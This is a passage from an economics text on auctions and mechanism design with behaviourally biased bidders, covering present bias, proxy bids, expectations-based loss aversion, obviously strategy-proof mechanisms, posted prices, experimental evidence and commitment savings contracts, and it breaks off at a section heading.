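A person whose preferences are only quasi-concave may prefer a coin toss between two options to either option alone. Suppose a bidder values a gamble at its worst outcome plus each possible improvement, weighted by 1 − (1 − q)², where q is the probability of doing at least that well. The weight is larger than q, so she is optimistic, and the ticket is worth 75 to her. The table shows what she would do if she knew that her only rival would leave at the current price.

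| Price | Worth of staying for certain | Chance of staying that she likes best | Worth of staying with that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35 | 100% | 35 |
| 60 | 15 | 80% | 16 |
| 75 | 0 | 50% | 6.25 |
| 90 | −15 | 20% | 1 |
| 100 | −25 | 0% | 0 |

The bidder sometimes stays in at 90, although the ticket is worth only 75 to her. Karni and Safra prove that in equilibrium, when each player responds as well as she can to the others, every quasi-concave bidder has a cut-off price. She stays in with positive probability below it and leaves once the price reaches it. The cut-off is the price at which even a tiny chance of winning stops being attractive, which is 100 in the example. Her leaving price therefore doesn't reveal her value, and she may beat a rival who values the ticket at 80.

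It is unclear whether she would follow the result of the coin toss. Dekel and colleagues point out that a person who prefers a coin toss to either option may want to toss again once the coin has landed. At a price of 80, this bidder prefers a 40 percent chance of staying. But if the result is to stay, she gets the ticket for certain, which is worth −5 to her, so she would rather leave. Dekel and colleagues find that if bidders consider only plans they would carry out after the toss, guaranteeing an equilibrium again requires betweenness.

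The optimistic bidder uses a version of the economist Menahem Yaari's theory, which adjusts probabilities instead of utilities. *Identification and Estimation of an Auction Model with Dual Risk-Averse Bidders* (Li, Lu and O'Keefe, 2025) fitted Yaari's theory to bids for United States Forest Service timber leases and found evidence of mild risk-seeking. The Forest Service sold the leases by first-price auction, so the data cannot show how the bidders would behave as a price rose.

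### An auction that lasts for weeks

Present bias concerns delay, not risk, so it can make a bidder behave differently in ascending and sealed-bid auctions even when the prize is certain. But if the price rises from zero to its final level within minutes, neither the delay until payment nor the delay until use changes along the way. The bidder therefore weighs payment and use the same way at every price and drops out at the price she would have written in a sealed bid.

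Now suppose that an auction lasts three weeks, with the price rising slowly to 50. On the closing day, it rises in quick steps until one bidder remains, and the winner pays at once. For one bidder, the prize would bring a benefit of 100 a month after the auction closes, and she has β = 0.6 and δ = 1. As in the sealed-bid auction, before the closing day she would be willing to pay up to 100 at the close, but on the day itself she would pay no more than 60.

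| Price at which the last rival leaves | Worth of winning to her early self | Worth to her closing-day self | Long-run gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36 | 20 | 60 |
| 60 | 24 | 0 | 40 |
| 80 | 12 | −20 | 20 |
| 110 | −6 | −50 | −10 |

A bidder who leaves at 60 misses a long-run gain of 20 if her last rival is willing to go to 80. She would have won the prize with a sealed bid on the first day.

Each self nevertheless has a dominant strategy. The closing-day self should leave at 60, as in a sealed-bid auction on that day. The earlier selves should stay in, because the bidder can then win only at prices below 60, and they would accept any of those prices. The second step of Karni and Safra's proof uses the same reasoning.

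The result changes if she enjoys the prize on the closing day and pays a month later. Her closing-day self would go up to about 167, while her early self still wants to stop at 100. If she is sophisticated, her early self can prevent this only by leaving the auction. Staying is worth 0.6 × 50 = 30 to her if the last rival stops at 50, but 0.6 × (100 − 140) = −24 if he stops at 140. She should stay in the first case and leave in the second, so she has no dominant strategy. If she is naive, she expects to stop at 100, so she stays. Against the rival who stops at 140, she wins and makes a long-run loss of 40.

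### Proxy bids as commitment

Many online auctions accept proxy bids. The bidder names a maximum, and the site raises her bid just enough to keep her ahead, up to that limit. If she can't change the maximum later, a proxy bid turns a slow ascending auction into an early sealed-bid one. A sophisticated bidder who has to pay on the closing day would enter a maximum of 100 on the first day.

Suppose the last rival's limit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 120. Without a proxy bid, she wins if that limit is below 60. With one, she also wins if it is between 60 and 100, which adds 6.7 to her average long-run gain. Her early self values this addition at 0.6 × 6.7 = 4, so she would pay up to 4 on the first day for the right to use a proxy bid. A partially naive bidder with β̃ = 0.8 expects to stay until the price reaches 80 and would pay only 1. A naive bidder would pay nothing, although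 she gains just as much if she uses a proxy bid for convenience.

The value of a proxy bid as a commitment depends on the site's rules. eBay's *Automatic bidding* page invites bidders who have been outbid to raise their maximum. Lowering it is harder, because eBay (2024) treats a bid as a binding contract and does not accept a change of mind as a reason to retract one. Another help page, *Retracting a bid*, allows retraction for reasons such as a mistyped amount or a significant change in the item's description. A proxy bid on eBay therefore binds a bidder whose later self would want to pay less. It does not help a bidder who enjoys the prize at once and pays later, because her closing-day self can raise the limit.

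The General Services Administration, which sells surplus property for the United States government, is more lenient. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, a bidder can lower a proxy bid as long as it stays at least one increment above the current high bid. On the closing day, with the price at 50, the biased bidder could cut her maximum from 100 to 60. She could commit herself to 100 by placing a fixed bid of that amount on the first day, since she cannot cancel a winning bid. But the site would show that bid to everyone at once, and if she won she would pay 100 and gain nothing.

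A buyer who wins with a proxy bid can still default when payment is due. GSA's *Terms and Conditions* require the balance in full by the closing date of the sale and allow the government to keep the deposit of a buyer who defaults. The deposit works like the fee for refusing to pay in a sealed-bid auction. A deposit of 10 would keep the biased buyer from defaulting at total prices up to 70, and a deposit of 40 would be needed at a price of 100.

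But she has to pay that deposit when she registers, and she discounts its later return. A deposit of 40 feels like a loss of 16 on that day, four times what the commitment is worth to her. If she could put the deposit on a credit card and pay the bill later, this loss would disappear, because the charge and the refund would both be in the future.

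## Auctions with bidders who come to expect to win

The disappointment-averse bidder in the ascending auction changed her mind because she had lost hope of a free ticket. In papers from 2006 to 2009, the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin made such hopes part of people's preferences. In their theory, called expectations-based loss aversion, people feel gains and losses relative to what they recently expected, and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. This matters for auctions because taking part in one creates expectations. A bidder who thinks she will probably win grows attached to the prize and will pay more to avoid losing it.

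### What an expectation adds to the price

Von Wangenheim (2019), in *English versus Vickrey Auctions with Loss Averse Bidders*, applies this theory to second-price and ascending auctions. Let θ be what the prize is worth to the bidder before any feelings of gain or loss, and let q be the chance of winning that she expected. The number η measures how much gains and losses matter to her, and λ, which is above 1, measures how much more a loss matters than a gain. If she wins, she feels a gain of η(1 − q)θ, which is larger the less she expected to win. If she loses, she feels a loss of ληqθ, which is larger the more she expected to win. In the simplest version, she has these feelings about the prize but not about money. Her gain from winning at price p instead of losing is then

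G(p) = θ + η(1 − q)θ + ληqθ − p.

Von Wangenheim draws his graphs with the illustrative values η = 0.3 and λ = 4. For a prize worth 100, these give G(p) = 130 + 90q − p. A bidder who was certain of losing will pay up to 130 because winning would be a pleasant surprise, while one who was certain of winning will pay up to 220 to avoid the disappointment of losing.

### No bid is best against every rival

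If q were fixed, bidding 130 + 90q would be her dominant strategy, since G falls steadily as the price rises. But her chance of winning depends on how her rivals bid. Suppose she believes the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum.

| Maximum rival bid | Her chance of winning | Her bid |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 81% | 203 |
| 400 | 42% | 168 |
| 1,000 | 14% | 143 |

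Each bid in the last column is the bidder's best bid given the expectation it creates. For example, a bidder who plans to bid 168 against the rivals in the second row expects to win 42 percent of the time, and with that expectation 168 is her best bid. Kőszegi and Rabin call such a plan a personal equilibrium, meaning that she still wants to carry it out once she has come to expect it.

If the highest rival bid is 160, winning is worth 43 to the bidder in the first row but −17 to the bidder in the last row, although the prize and the price are the same. A bidder's gain from winning depends on both the price and how strong she thought her rivals were, so she has no dominant strategy.

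She may have two consistent plans against the same rival. Suppose he is certain to bid 150. If she expects to lose, she will pay at most 130, so she loses. If she expects to win, she will pay up to 220, so she wins. The plan to lose is better for her because it gives her zero, while the plan to win has her pay 150 for a prize worth 100. Kőszegi and Rabin call the best of her consistent plans the preferred personal equilibrium.

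These calculations assume that she forms her expectation before she bids and cannot change it by bidding differently. That fits someone who has looked forward to an auction for weeks and bids at the last minute. If she has to bid long before she learns the result, her expectation may adjust to her bid. In the example, she would then bid 10 + 180q, which still depends on her chance of winning.

Rosato and Tymula (2019), in *Loss Aversion and Competition in Vickrey Auctions*, tested whether the number of rivals affects bids. Each subject bid for the same prize three times, against a known number of rivals each time. The theory implies that more rivals make a bidder less hopeful, and so usually less willing to pay, when the prize is a real object. It implies no such change when the prize is money, because the bidder feels the prize and the price as a single gain or loss.

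For four of the six products, the average bid fell by 7 percent when the number of bidders rose from three to twelve. Bids for prizes with a fixed cash value did not change significantly. About as many subjects raised their bids as lowered them when they faced more rivals, but those who lowered them did so by more. Another 14.6 percent never changed their bids, as the classical theory predicts. Other experiments on whether expectations shape people's sense of gain and loss have also had mixed results, including failures to replicate an early positive finding.

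### Correct expectations do not restore the guarantee

A present-biased bidder is already biased when she enters a second-price auction. The bias changes her best bid, but she still has a dominant strategy. With loss aversion, the auction itself changes the bidder's preferences. If she is convinced that she will win whatever the competition, her expected probability of winning, q, is fixed at 1, and her dominant strategy is to bid 220. A bidder with correct expectations has no dominant strategy, because her q depends on the strength of her rivals.

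The loss-averse bidder also cannot regain a dominant strategy by binding her later self, as the sophisticated bidder did in the two-bid penalty mechanism, because she makes no further choices after bidding in a second-price auction.

### Losing hope as the price rises

In an ascending auction, the bidder learns at every price whether her rivals are still in. Von Wangenheim assumes that she updates her expectation each time, immediately feels the change as a gain or a loss, and foresees these feelings when she plans her bidding.

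This example changes only the scale of one of his. A bidder who values the prize at 100 plans to stay until the price reaches 160. Her only rival is equally likely to leave at any price from 0 to 200, and in fact he leaves at 120.

| Moment | Her chance of winning | Feeling since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | |
| Price of 80, rival still in | 67% | −16 |
| Just below 120, rival still in | 50% | −20 |
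| Rival leaves at 120 | 100% | +15 |

Her feelings add up to −21. In a sealed-bid auction with the same bids, her expected chance of winning would go straight from 80 to 100 percent, and she would feel a gain of 6. Since losses weigh more than gains, she dislikes every swing in her hopes that a sealed bid would have avoided. Von Wangenheim concludes that, for any given set of maximum bids, a loss-averse bidder is at least as well off in the sealed-bid format. She would therefore like to use a proxy bid and not watch the auction. The present-biased bidder wanted a proxy bid to stop her later self from leaving early.

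The plan to stay until 160 would also fail if the rival kept going. Suppose the price is 150 and she will leave at the next step unless he leaves first, which has a 1 percent chance of happening. If she leaves now, she gives up that chance and feels a loss of 0.01 × 120 = 1.2. If she stays, she will almost certainly feel the same loss a moment later. Staying makes a difference only if he leaves first, and she then pays 150 for a prize worth 100 and feels a pleasant surprise of about 30. She would be about 20 worse off, so she leaves now.

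The same reasoning rules out any plan to leave at a price above 130, because its last step is never worth taking. In general she leaves at (1 + η)θ or earlier. By that price she expects to lose, so she values the prize as a bidder with no expectation of winning would.

The bidder would have liked to commit to a higher limit at the start. A bidder with a very high limit is nearly certain to win, so her hopes hardly fall as the price rises. Suppose two bidders have values that are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. With η = 0.3 and λ = 4, von Wangenheim's formulas give the following bids.

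| Value | Sealed bid | Leaving price if she could commit herself | Leaving price if she can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| 50 | 88 | 51 | 51 |
| 70 | 135 | 104 | 91 |
| 90 | 190 | 223 | 117 |

The ascending auction has several equilibria, and the last column shows the one the bidders like best. The third column shows the lowest prices that could form an equilibrium if both bidders could commit. The bidder with a value of 90 would like to commit to staying in until 223 but will leave at 117. The bidder with a value of 20 wants to leave early, before she comes to expect to win, and can do so without a commitment.

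### Which format earns more

Von Wangenheim proves that if bidders update their expectations immediately, the sealed-bid second-price auction earns strictly more on average than the ascending auction. Everyone with any chance of winning bids more than (1 + η)θ in the sealed-bid auction, while nobody bids above that amount in the ascending auction. With the numbers above, the sealed-bid auction raises 58.3 on average. The ascending auction raises 33.2 in the equilibrium bidders like best and at most 43.3 in any other. Without loss aversion, both formats would raise 33.3.

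The ranking holds under several changes to the model. It holds with more than two bidders, because the last two face the same limit, although each bidder's exit price then depends on when the others left. It also holds if bidders have wrong beliefs about their rivals, as long as they think any price might win, and if they feel losses of money as well as of the prize. With η = 0.4 and λ = 3 for both money and the prize, a bidder with the highest possible value of 100 bids about 118 in the sealed-bid auction and leaves the ascending auction at 64 or earlier.

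The result depends on how quickly expectations change. If the bidder still measures gains and losses against what she expected before the auction began, the two formats are strategically equivalent. The evidence on speed is unsettled. Von Wangenheim cites an experiment by Smith as a sign that people adjust quickly, but Balzer, Rosato and von Wangenheim (2022), in *Dutch vs. first-price auctions with expectations-based loss-averse bidders*, cite a later version of it as a sign that adjustment takes time.

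Few experiments compare revenue from the two formats using real goods. Von Wangenheim knew of only one in a laboratory, by Schindler in 2003, in which the ascending auction raised 14 percent less than the sealed-bid auction. Lucking-Reiley found no significant difference in a field experiment with collectable cards, but could not fully control who took part. Sealed-bid auctions also raise more in many laboratory experiments with cash prizes, but loss aversion can explain that only if subjects don't think of the prize as money. A simpler explanation is that subjects misunderstand the sealed-bid format.

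### Auctions in which the price falls

Loss aversion also makes bidders behave differently in the descending auction and the first-price sealed-bid auction, neither of which has a dominant strategy even for classical bidders. As the price falls and nobody buys, a bidder becomes more confident that she will win. When she is about to stop the clock, she is almost certain of it, and her attachment to the prize is strongest. Balzer and colleagues show that, if she is loss-averse only about the prize, she stops at 1 + ηλ times the average value of her strongest rival, conditional on that rival's value being below her own. The bidder with a value of 90 stops at 99, whereas she would bid 83 in the first-price auction and 45 without loss aversion.

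| Format | Average revenue in the example |
|---|---|
| Descending | 73.3 |
| First-price sealed-bid | 58.3 |
| Second-price sealed-bid | 58.3 |
| Ascending | 33.2 |

Balzer and colleagues prove that this ranking holds generally in their model. It fits Lucking-Reiley's finding that descending auctions earned 30 percent more than first-price ones. Impatience also fits that finding, as does Nakajima's explanation that bidders overvalue certainty. Like Nakajima, Balzer and colleagues would test for impatience by raising the stakes. To separate loss aversion from Nakajima's explanation, they note that no bidder in his model ever pays more than her value, whereas the bidder with a value of 90 does here.

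### The timing of an auction as part of its design

Because expectations take time to form, the timing of a mechanism's stages can matter even without discounting. *Mechanism Design with News Utility* (Duraj 2018) studies people who feel each change in their expectations as a gain or a loss and correctly foresee how they will act later. If the organiser announces an auction, takes the bids and reveals the result all at once, bidders have no time to form expectations. The bidder compares the result with having no prize, so q is zero and G(p) is 130 − p, whoever her rivals are. Bidding 130 is then a dominant strategy. An organiser who holds regular auctions would find it hard to keep surprising people this way.

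When there is a delay between joining an auction and bidding, the self who joins and the self who bids have different aims. The first self feels the surprise of having to pay, but the second is over it and ignores it, so she may bid more than the first would like. The first self foresees this and may join only if the auctioneer pays her to. Duraj shows that the delay can still raise the auctioneer's revenue when bidders strongly dislike losing money. He conjectures that it would be profitable more often with naive bidders, who would expect their later selves to keep to the plan and so would not ask for the payment.

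Delays can also make lying worthwhile under rules where honesty is normally a best reply to the honesty of others. Suppose a town will build a park if residents' reported values add up to more than its cost. One resident values the park at 100 and has η = 0.5 and λ = 4, a stronger loss aversion than von Wangenheim allows. If an honest report gives the park a 10 percent chance and a low report gives it none, honesty brings her an expected benefit of 10. But she will get her hopes up while she waits for the decision, and her expected disappointment, minus the expected pleasure of a good surprise, is 13.5. She would rather report a low value, even if she paid nothing for the park. If the town announced the decision as soon as she reported, she would have no reason to lie.

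## Posted prices and other mechanisms with a single decision

When a shop posts a price, each customer only decides whether to buy the item at that price. She doesn't need to guess what anyone else will pay, and she makes no later move in the sale that could undo her decision. In earlier examples, people lost their dominant strategy because their best bid depended on what rivals would do, or because a later self would not follow the plan. Pycia and Troyan (2023), in *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design*, prove that in mechanisms that avoid both problems, where everyone has a best action even if her preferences change later, each person in effect chooses once from a menu.

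### Dominant strategies that are obvious

Pycia and Troyan build on Li's *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017), which examines why people find the dominant strategy more easily in an ascending auction than in a sealed-bid one. Suppose a bidder in a sealed-bid second-price auction values the prize at $40. A bid of $40 may win nothing, and a bid of $50 may win at a price of $10. To see that $40 is still the better bid, she has to compare the two bids against each possible rival bid, which economists call contingent reasoning.

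In an ascending auction she can skip it. When the price is $30, she gets zero by leaving and at least zero by staying in until $40. When the price is $41, she gets zero by leaving and at most zero by staying.

Li calls a strategy obviously dominant if, at any point where a person could first depart from it, the worst possible result of following it is at least as good as the best possible result of departing. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every participant has such a strategy, whatever her preferences. The ascending auction is obviously strategy-proof, but the sealed-bid second-price auction is not.

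The definition assumes that the person will carry out her own plan. Staying in at $30 is safe only if the bidder does leave at $40. It can also assume great foresight. In Pycia and Troyan's chess example, if White can force a win, the strategy that forces it is obviously dominant because its worst result is a win, but finding it can mean planning many moves ahead.

### Planning all, one or none of one's own moves

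Pycia and Troyan therefore vary how many of a person's own future moves she can plan. At each point she plans the moves she can foresee. That plan must be at least as good as any other action now, whatever she or anyone else does at the moves she can't foresee.

| Own future moves she can plan | Name of the standard | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Obviously strategy-proof | Ascending auction | Sealed-bid second-price auction |
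| Only the next | One-step simple | Ascending auction | Chess, even if White can force a win |
| None | Strongly obviously strategy-proof | Posted price | Ascending auction |

A mechanism that meets a stricter standard also meets the looser ones.

Li illustrates looking one step ahead with a bidder who values the prize at $40 when the price rises by $1 at a time. At $1 she plans to stay now and leave at $2, which can't leave her worse off and might win her the prize for $1. At $2 she instead plans to stay now and leave at $3. Like Strotz's spendthrift, she drops each plan after its first step, but her preferences never change. She ends up leaving at $40, as she should.

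To state the strictest standard formally, let a be an action she could take now, r everything she does later, and s everything that other people and chance do. Let u(a, r, s) be her payoff as she judges it now. The action a* is strongly obviously dominant if

min u(a*, r, s) ≥ max u(a, r, s) for every other action a,

where the minimum and the maximum each range over all possible r and s. In words, the worst that can follow the prescribed action is at least as good as the best that can follow any other, even if her own later selves do their worst after the first and their best after the second. Obvious dominance uses the same inequality, but assumes that she follows her plan after a*.

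A posted price passes this test. If the item is worth $40 to the buyer and the price is $30, accepting gives her $10 for certain and refusing gives her nothing. In the ascending auction, staying in at $30 could lose her $20 if her later self refuses to leave and wins at $60, so staying is not strongly obviously dominant. Leaving isn't either, because it gives her nothing and staying might win her the item at $30.

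### Why later selves do no harm

Strong obvious dominance treats a bidder's later selves as other participants, at least for moves within the mechanism. The r in the formula covers anything those later selves might do. Pycia and Troyan conclude that it is in a person's interest to follow a strongly obviously dominant plan even if her preferences are time-inconsistent or she fears that she will slip up later. They don't need to assume that she is sophisticated or naive, because her perceived bias β̃ is a way of forecasting r, and no forecast of r changes her best action.

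A hypothetical example shows how a looser standard fails. On Monday a woman can take a book or a voucher that she can exchange on Thursday for a concert ticket or a meal. On Monday she values the ticket at 10, the book at 5 and the meal at 0, but by Thursday she will be hungry and will choose the meal.

Taking the voucher and then the ticket is an obviously dominant strategy on Monday, because it leads to the best result available. But choosing the voucher on Monday is not strongly obviously dominant, because her later self could exchange it for the meal. If she is naive, she takes the voucher and ends up with the meal, and if she is sophisticated, she takes the book. If the organiser offers the ticket, the book and the meal on one menu on Monday, she takes the ticket in either case.

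A person whose only problem is changing preferences does not need all the protection of strong obvious dominance. In *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, Zhang (2026) separates the two things this condition protects against.

| | She follows her plan later | She may do anything later |
|---|---|---|
| She can compare actions case by case | Dominant | Action-proof |
| She compares only the worst case with the best | Obviously dominant | Strongly obviously dominant |

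In an action-proof mechanism, the recommended action is at least as good as any other for every combination of the bidder's later moves and her rivals' behaviour. This protects her from her later selves, as long as she can compare actions separately for each combination. The sealed-bid second-price auction is action-proof because each bidder moves only once.

Most people find an ascending auction easier to understand than a sealed bid, but the ascending auction is not action-proof. This is why the sophisticated bidder in the three-week auction, who knew that her closing-day self would stay in too long, had no dominant strategy before that day. A binding sealed bid on the first day would have given her one.

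### Why there is only one choice from a menu

Pycia and Troyan assume that a mechanism must work for people with any ranking of the possible results, except that everyone prefers more money to less. Under this assumption, they prove that each person in a strongly obviously strategy-proof mechanism has at most one move that affects her own result, once branches that nobody would ever follow are removed.

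The voucher example shows why. If a first move leads to a second choice between two outcomes, some people will rank the alternative to the first move between those outcomes. They might regret either the first move or its alternative. The designer can avoid this only by removing some of the outcomes or by moving the whole choice to the start.

Every such mechanism is therefore equivalent to one in which each person in turn chooses from a menu that may depend on earlier choices. When money is involved, the menu lists items with their prices. Without money, the mechanism resembles random priority, in which people take turns, in random order, picking one of the remaining objects. The one exception is a person with only two possible results, who may say which she prefers and let other people's choices determine whether she gets it.

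### What a posted price costs

A seller who posts prices has to choose them before learning what buyers would pay. Suppose two bidders each have a value for an item that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A second-price auction gives the item to the bidder with the higher value, which averages 0.667.

Instead, the seller could offer the item to the first bidder at 0.5 and, if she refuses, give it to the second for free. The first bidder accepts half the time, and her value is then 0.75 on average. When she refuses, the item goes to the second bidder, whose value is 0.5 on average. The expected value is ½ × 0.75 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.625. No other price does better, because 0.5 is the item's average value to the second bidder.

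The seller can recover some of the loss by using the exception for people with two possible results. The seller asks the first bidder whether she would pay 1/3. If she says no, the second bidder gets the item for free. If she says yes, the seller offers it to the second bidder at 2/3, and the first bidder buys it at 1/3 only if the second bidder refuses. Saying yes is still strongly obviously dominant for her if her value is above 1/3, since at worst she gets nothing, which is what she would get by saying no.

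| Procedure | Average value of the item to the person who gets it | How often the bidder with the lower value gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Give it away at random | 0.500 | 1 time in 2 |
| Offer it at 0.5, then give it away | 0.625 | 1 time in 4 |
| Offer it at 1/3, with a chance for the second bidder to buy at 2/3 | 0.648 | 1 time in 6 |
| Second-price or ascending auction | 0.667 | Never |

The loss remains modest with more bidders. If the seller approaches ten bidders one at a time with falling prices that start at 0.85, the average value is 0.861, compared with 0.909 in an auction. Pycia and Troyan show that the strictest standard generally rules out always giving the item to the bidder who values it most. By contrast, moving from the loosest standard to one-step simplicity involves no loss when each person either gets the item or doesn't.

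The seller's revenue follows a similar pattern. If he offers the item to the first bidder at 0.625 and then to the second at 0.5, he earns 0.391 on average, more than the 0.333 from a second-price auction without a reserve price. He would earn 0.417 from a second-price auction with a reserve price of 0.5, which is the most any auction can earn here. Pycia and Troyan suggest that simplicity helps explain why sellers use posted prices so widely. They cite research showing that eBay, which began as an auction site, shifted sharply towards posted prices in the 2000s.

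Present bias causes a further loss. Suppose both bidders have β = 0.6, pay immediately and benefit later. The first bidder then accepts a price of 0.5 only if 0.6 times her value is at least 0.5, which requires a value of at least 0.83. This is still her dominant strategy that day, but the recipient's average value for the item falls from 0.625 to 0.569. In the second-price auction, the same bias reduces both bids in the same proportion, so the bidder with the higher value still wins. To avoid the loss, a seller who posts prices must either know β and lower the price to 0.3, or collect the payment when the benefit arrives.

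### Decisions after the sale

These guarantees cover only the moves inside the mechanism. Li notes that his framework assumes the mechanism describes everything participants can do to each other, so it rules out one bidder paying another or breaking his window after an auction. If such moves were possible, he adds, people would often have no dominant strategy.

A buyer's decision whether to use what she bought also lies outside the sale. Suppose that on Monday the gym offers person 1 from the class example the last place at a price of 2, which she owes on Friday whether or not she comes. If she is naive, she accepts and then stays at home. If she is sophisticated, she declines. The reasons are the same as in the second-price auction. Each answer is best given her own forecast, but the offer protects her only against surprises from other buyers and from her later selves' moves within the sale.

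Treating Friday's decision as part of the mechanism would not help. Accepting would give her −2 if she stays at home and 2.8 on average if she goes whenever she can, while declining would give her zero, so neither answer would be strongly obviously dominant.

Seeing the price before choosing can still help a sophisticated buyer in such cases. In the one-bid penalty auction, person 1 wanted to win at penalties between 2 and 24 but not at lower ones, so she had no dominant bid. If the gym names the penalty, she can accept any offer between 2 and 24 and refuse the rest. Because she doesn't have to cover all penalties with one bid, her gain no longer has to fall steadily as the penalty rises. But the gym has to find a suitable penalty itself, and a naive person would still accept a penalty of 1, stay at home and pay it.

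### Which dominant strategies people recognise

A dominant strategy helps people only if they play it. In the 1987 experiment by Kagel and colleagues, 76 percent of ascending auctions ended at the price that theory predicts, and sealed-bid auctions did much less often. Li compared the two formats with 144 subjects in groups of four. Each subject learned what a cash prize was worth to her, bid in ten rounds of either a sealed-bid or an ascending auction, and then played ten rounds of an unfamiliar variant with a random surcharge. Since subjects received their earnings at the end of the session, present bias can't explain their mistakes.

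Li measured how far the second-highest bid was from the second-highest value. In a perfect auction the gap would be zero.

| Rounds | Sealed bid | Ascending |
|---|---|---|
| Standard auction, 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Standard auction, 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| With surcharge, 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| With surcharge, 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |

These gaps are large, because a winner who faced truthful rivals would have earned only about $4 on average.

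Li also tested a mechanism with a single choice. Each group divided four cash prizes worth up to $1.25, whose amounts everyone could see. Some groups submitted ranked lists, which a computer processed in order of priority. Subjects in other groups took turns picking from the remaining prizes. Ranking the prizes from highest to lowest is the dominant strategy, but 29 percent of the lists contained errors. As a result, 36 percent of the games with lists missed the outcome that theory predicts, compared with 7 percent of the games in which subjects took turns. Li acknowledges that other economists attribute this difference to loss aversion. A person who hates disappointment may avoid ranking a prize first if she is unlikely to get it.

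In an experiment that Zhang reviews, Bó and Hakimov separated the effect of picking objects one at a time from the effect of knowing that each pick is final. When subjects picked one object at a time but the computer could reject a pick and ask for another, they played truthfully 75 percent of the time. This was not significantly different from the 72 percent when they submitted lists. When each pick was final, they played truthfully 98 percent of the time. This suggests that people benefit from knowing that they will get what they choose, as they do with a posted price.

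In auctions, however, a final choice at each price may matter less than watching the price rise. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, in *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*, summarise an experiment in which they repeated Li's auctions and added versions between the two formats. In one version, subjects submitted a sealed bid, then watched a rising clock determine the result and could not act again. This version is still strategically a sealed-bid auction and is not obviously strategy-proof.

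| Change to the auction | Share of the ascending auction's advantage |
|---|---|
| Showing a clock after the sealed bids | About half |
| Letting subjects bid while the clock runs | 12 percent, not statistically significant |
| Letting them see rivals leave | Almost 40 percent |

Only the second change makes the dominant strategy obvious in Li's sense, and it had the smallest effect. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch conclude that people discover dominant strategies from feedback rather than by looking for them.

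Zhang offers another explanation, that a clock leads people to compare neighbouring bids. Suppose a bidder values the prize at $3.50, bids are in whole dollars, and a tie for the highest bid means no sale. Her dominant bid is $4. She has to consider rival bids of $4, $5 and $6 to see that it beats $7, but only a rival bid of $4 to see that it beats $5, since $5 would then win at a price above her value. A rising clock goes through the bids one step at a time. But the passive clock also shows subjects what happened to their own bids, so the experiment can't separate Zhang's explanation from learning by feedback.

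Merely describing an auction as a posted price doesn't seem to make bidding more truthful. Zhang cites an experiment by Gonczarowski and colleagues in which some subjects were told that their rivals' bids set a price and that their own bid determined only whether they bought at it. With five bidders, these subjects bid truthfully no more often than those who read the usual rules. Unlike shoppers, they still had to bid before they knew the price.

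Asking people to decide step by step can also fail to improve the outcome. In a 2026 experiment by Brown, Stephenson and Velez, participants divided a fixed quantity under an obviously strategy-proof procedure that asked them repeatedly whether to stop or to let their share change by one more unit. More of their actions fitted the dominant strategy than when they stated their desired share in a single step, but the group reached the predicted division no more often. The researchers attribute this to mistakes that accumulated over several moves.

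Mistakes accumulate less when there is only one decision, but that decision can still be hard. Zhang points out that solving a Sudoku puzzle meets the strictest of Pycia and Troyan's standards of simplicity, because the solver faces no rivals and the right solution beats every wrong one, but the right solution can be hard to find. A shopper who faces one price makes one comparison, but a shopper who faces a long menu of bundles and prices may have trouble finding her best option, even though it doesn't depend on what anyone else does.

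## Savings and loan contracts that depend on people revealing their own bias

A customer who signs a savings or loan contract isn't competing with anyone, so her best choice doesn't depend on what other people do. But the right terms depend on facts that only she knows, such as how badly she will need money next month and how strongly she will want to spend it. The bank has to rely on what she reports, and when she reports, she may no longer want what she wanted when she signed.

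### A saver who learns her needs later

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study a person who plans her savings before she knows her needs. Next month she will divide a budget between spending c and savings k. Her need θ will be high if her car breaks down and low if nothing goes wrong. It averages 1, and nobody else can observe it. Today she values each division at θU(c) + W(k), because both amounts lie in the future and β, which discounts them equally, cancels. Next month she will value it at θU(c) + βW(k).

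Without present bias, she should keep every option open. If her needs never varied, she should commit herself to a single plan. With both bias and varying needs, the designer looks for the set of options that is best by today's preferences, knowing that next month's self will choose among them. Equivalently, he can ask next month's self to report her need and assign her a division (c(θ), k(θ)). She will report truthfully only if, for every need θ and every false report θ′,

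θU(c(θ)) + βW(k(θ)) ≥ θU(c(θ′)) + βW(k(θ′)).

The designer's objective leaves β out, but this constraint includes it, because one self makes the plan and another carries it out.

Two levels of need are enough to show the effect. In an earlier version with the same title, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2003) plot a case in which need is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2. Let the budget be 100 and the utility of any amount x be −100/x, so each extra dollar matters less than the last. Today she wants to spend 47.2 if her need is low and 52.3 if it is high.

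The designer could offer only these two plans. If next month's self has a low need, taking the plan meant for a high need gives her 0.8 × 0.205 = 0.164 more immediate utility but 0.201 less later utility, which she counts as a loss of 0.201β. She therefore tells the truth if β is at least 0.164/0.201, or about 0.82.

| β | Spending if she chooses freely (low need, high need) | Spending under the best options | Cost of free choice | Cost of the best options |
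|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 48.5, 53.6 | 47.2, 52.3 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 51.7, 56.7 | 49.3, 54.0 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 53.6, 58.6 | 50, 50 | 1.61 | 0.25 |

The last two columns show how many of her 100 dollars she would give up today to get her ideal plan instead. At β = 0.9 the two plans work perfectly even though she is biased. She would like to spend slightly more than 47.2, but the only alternative is 52.3, and she prefers 47.2 to that.

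At β = 0.7 she would lie, so the designer raises spending in both plans until the low-need self is just willing to choose the smaller amount. At β = 0.6 he offers a single plan. A self with a need of 0.8 then behaves like an unbiased person with a need of 0.8/0.6 = 1.33, which is above her highest possible need of 1.2, so any extra spending he allowed for bad months would tempt her in good months too. Amador and colleagues show that the switch to a single plan comes when β falls to the ratio of the low need to the high need, 0.8/1.2 ≈ 0.67.

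### When a savings floor is the best contract

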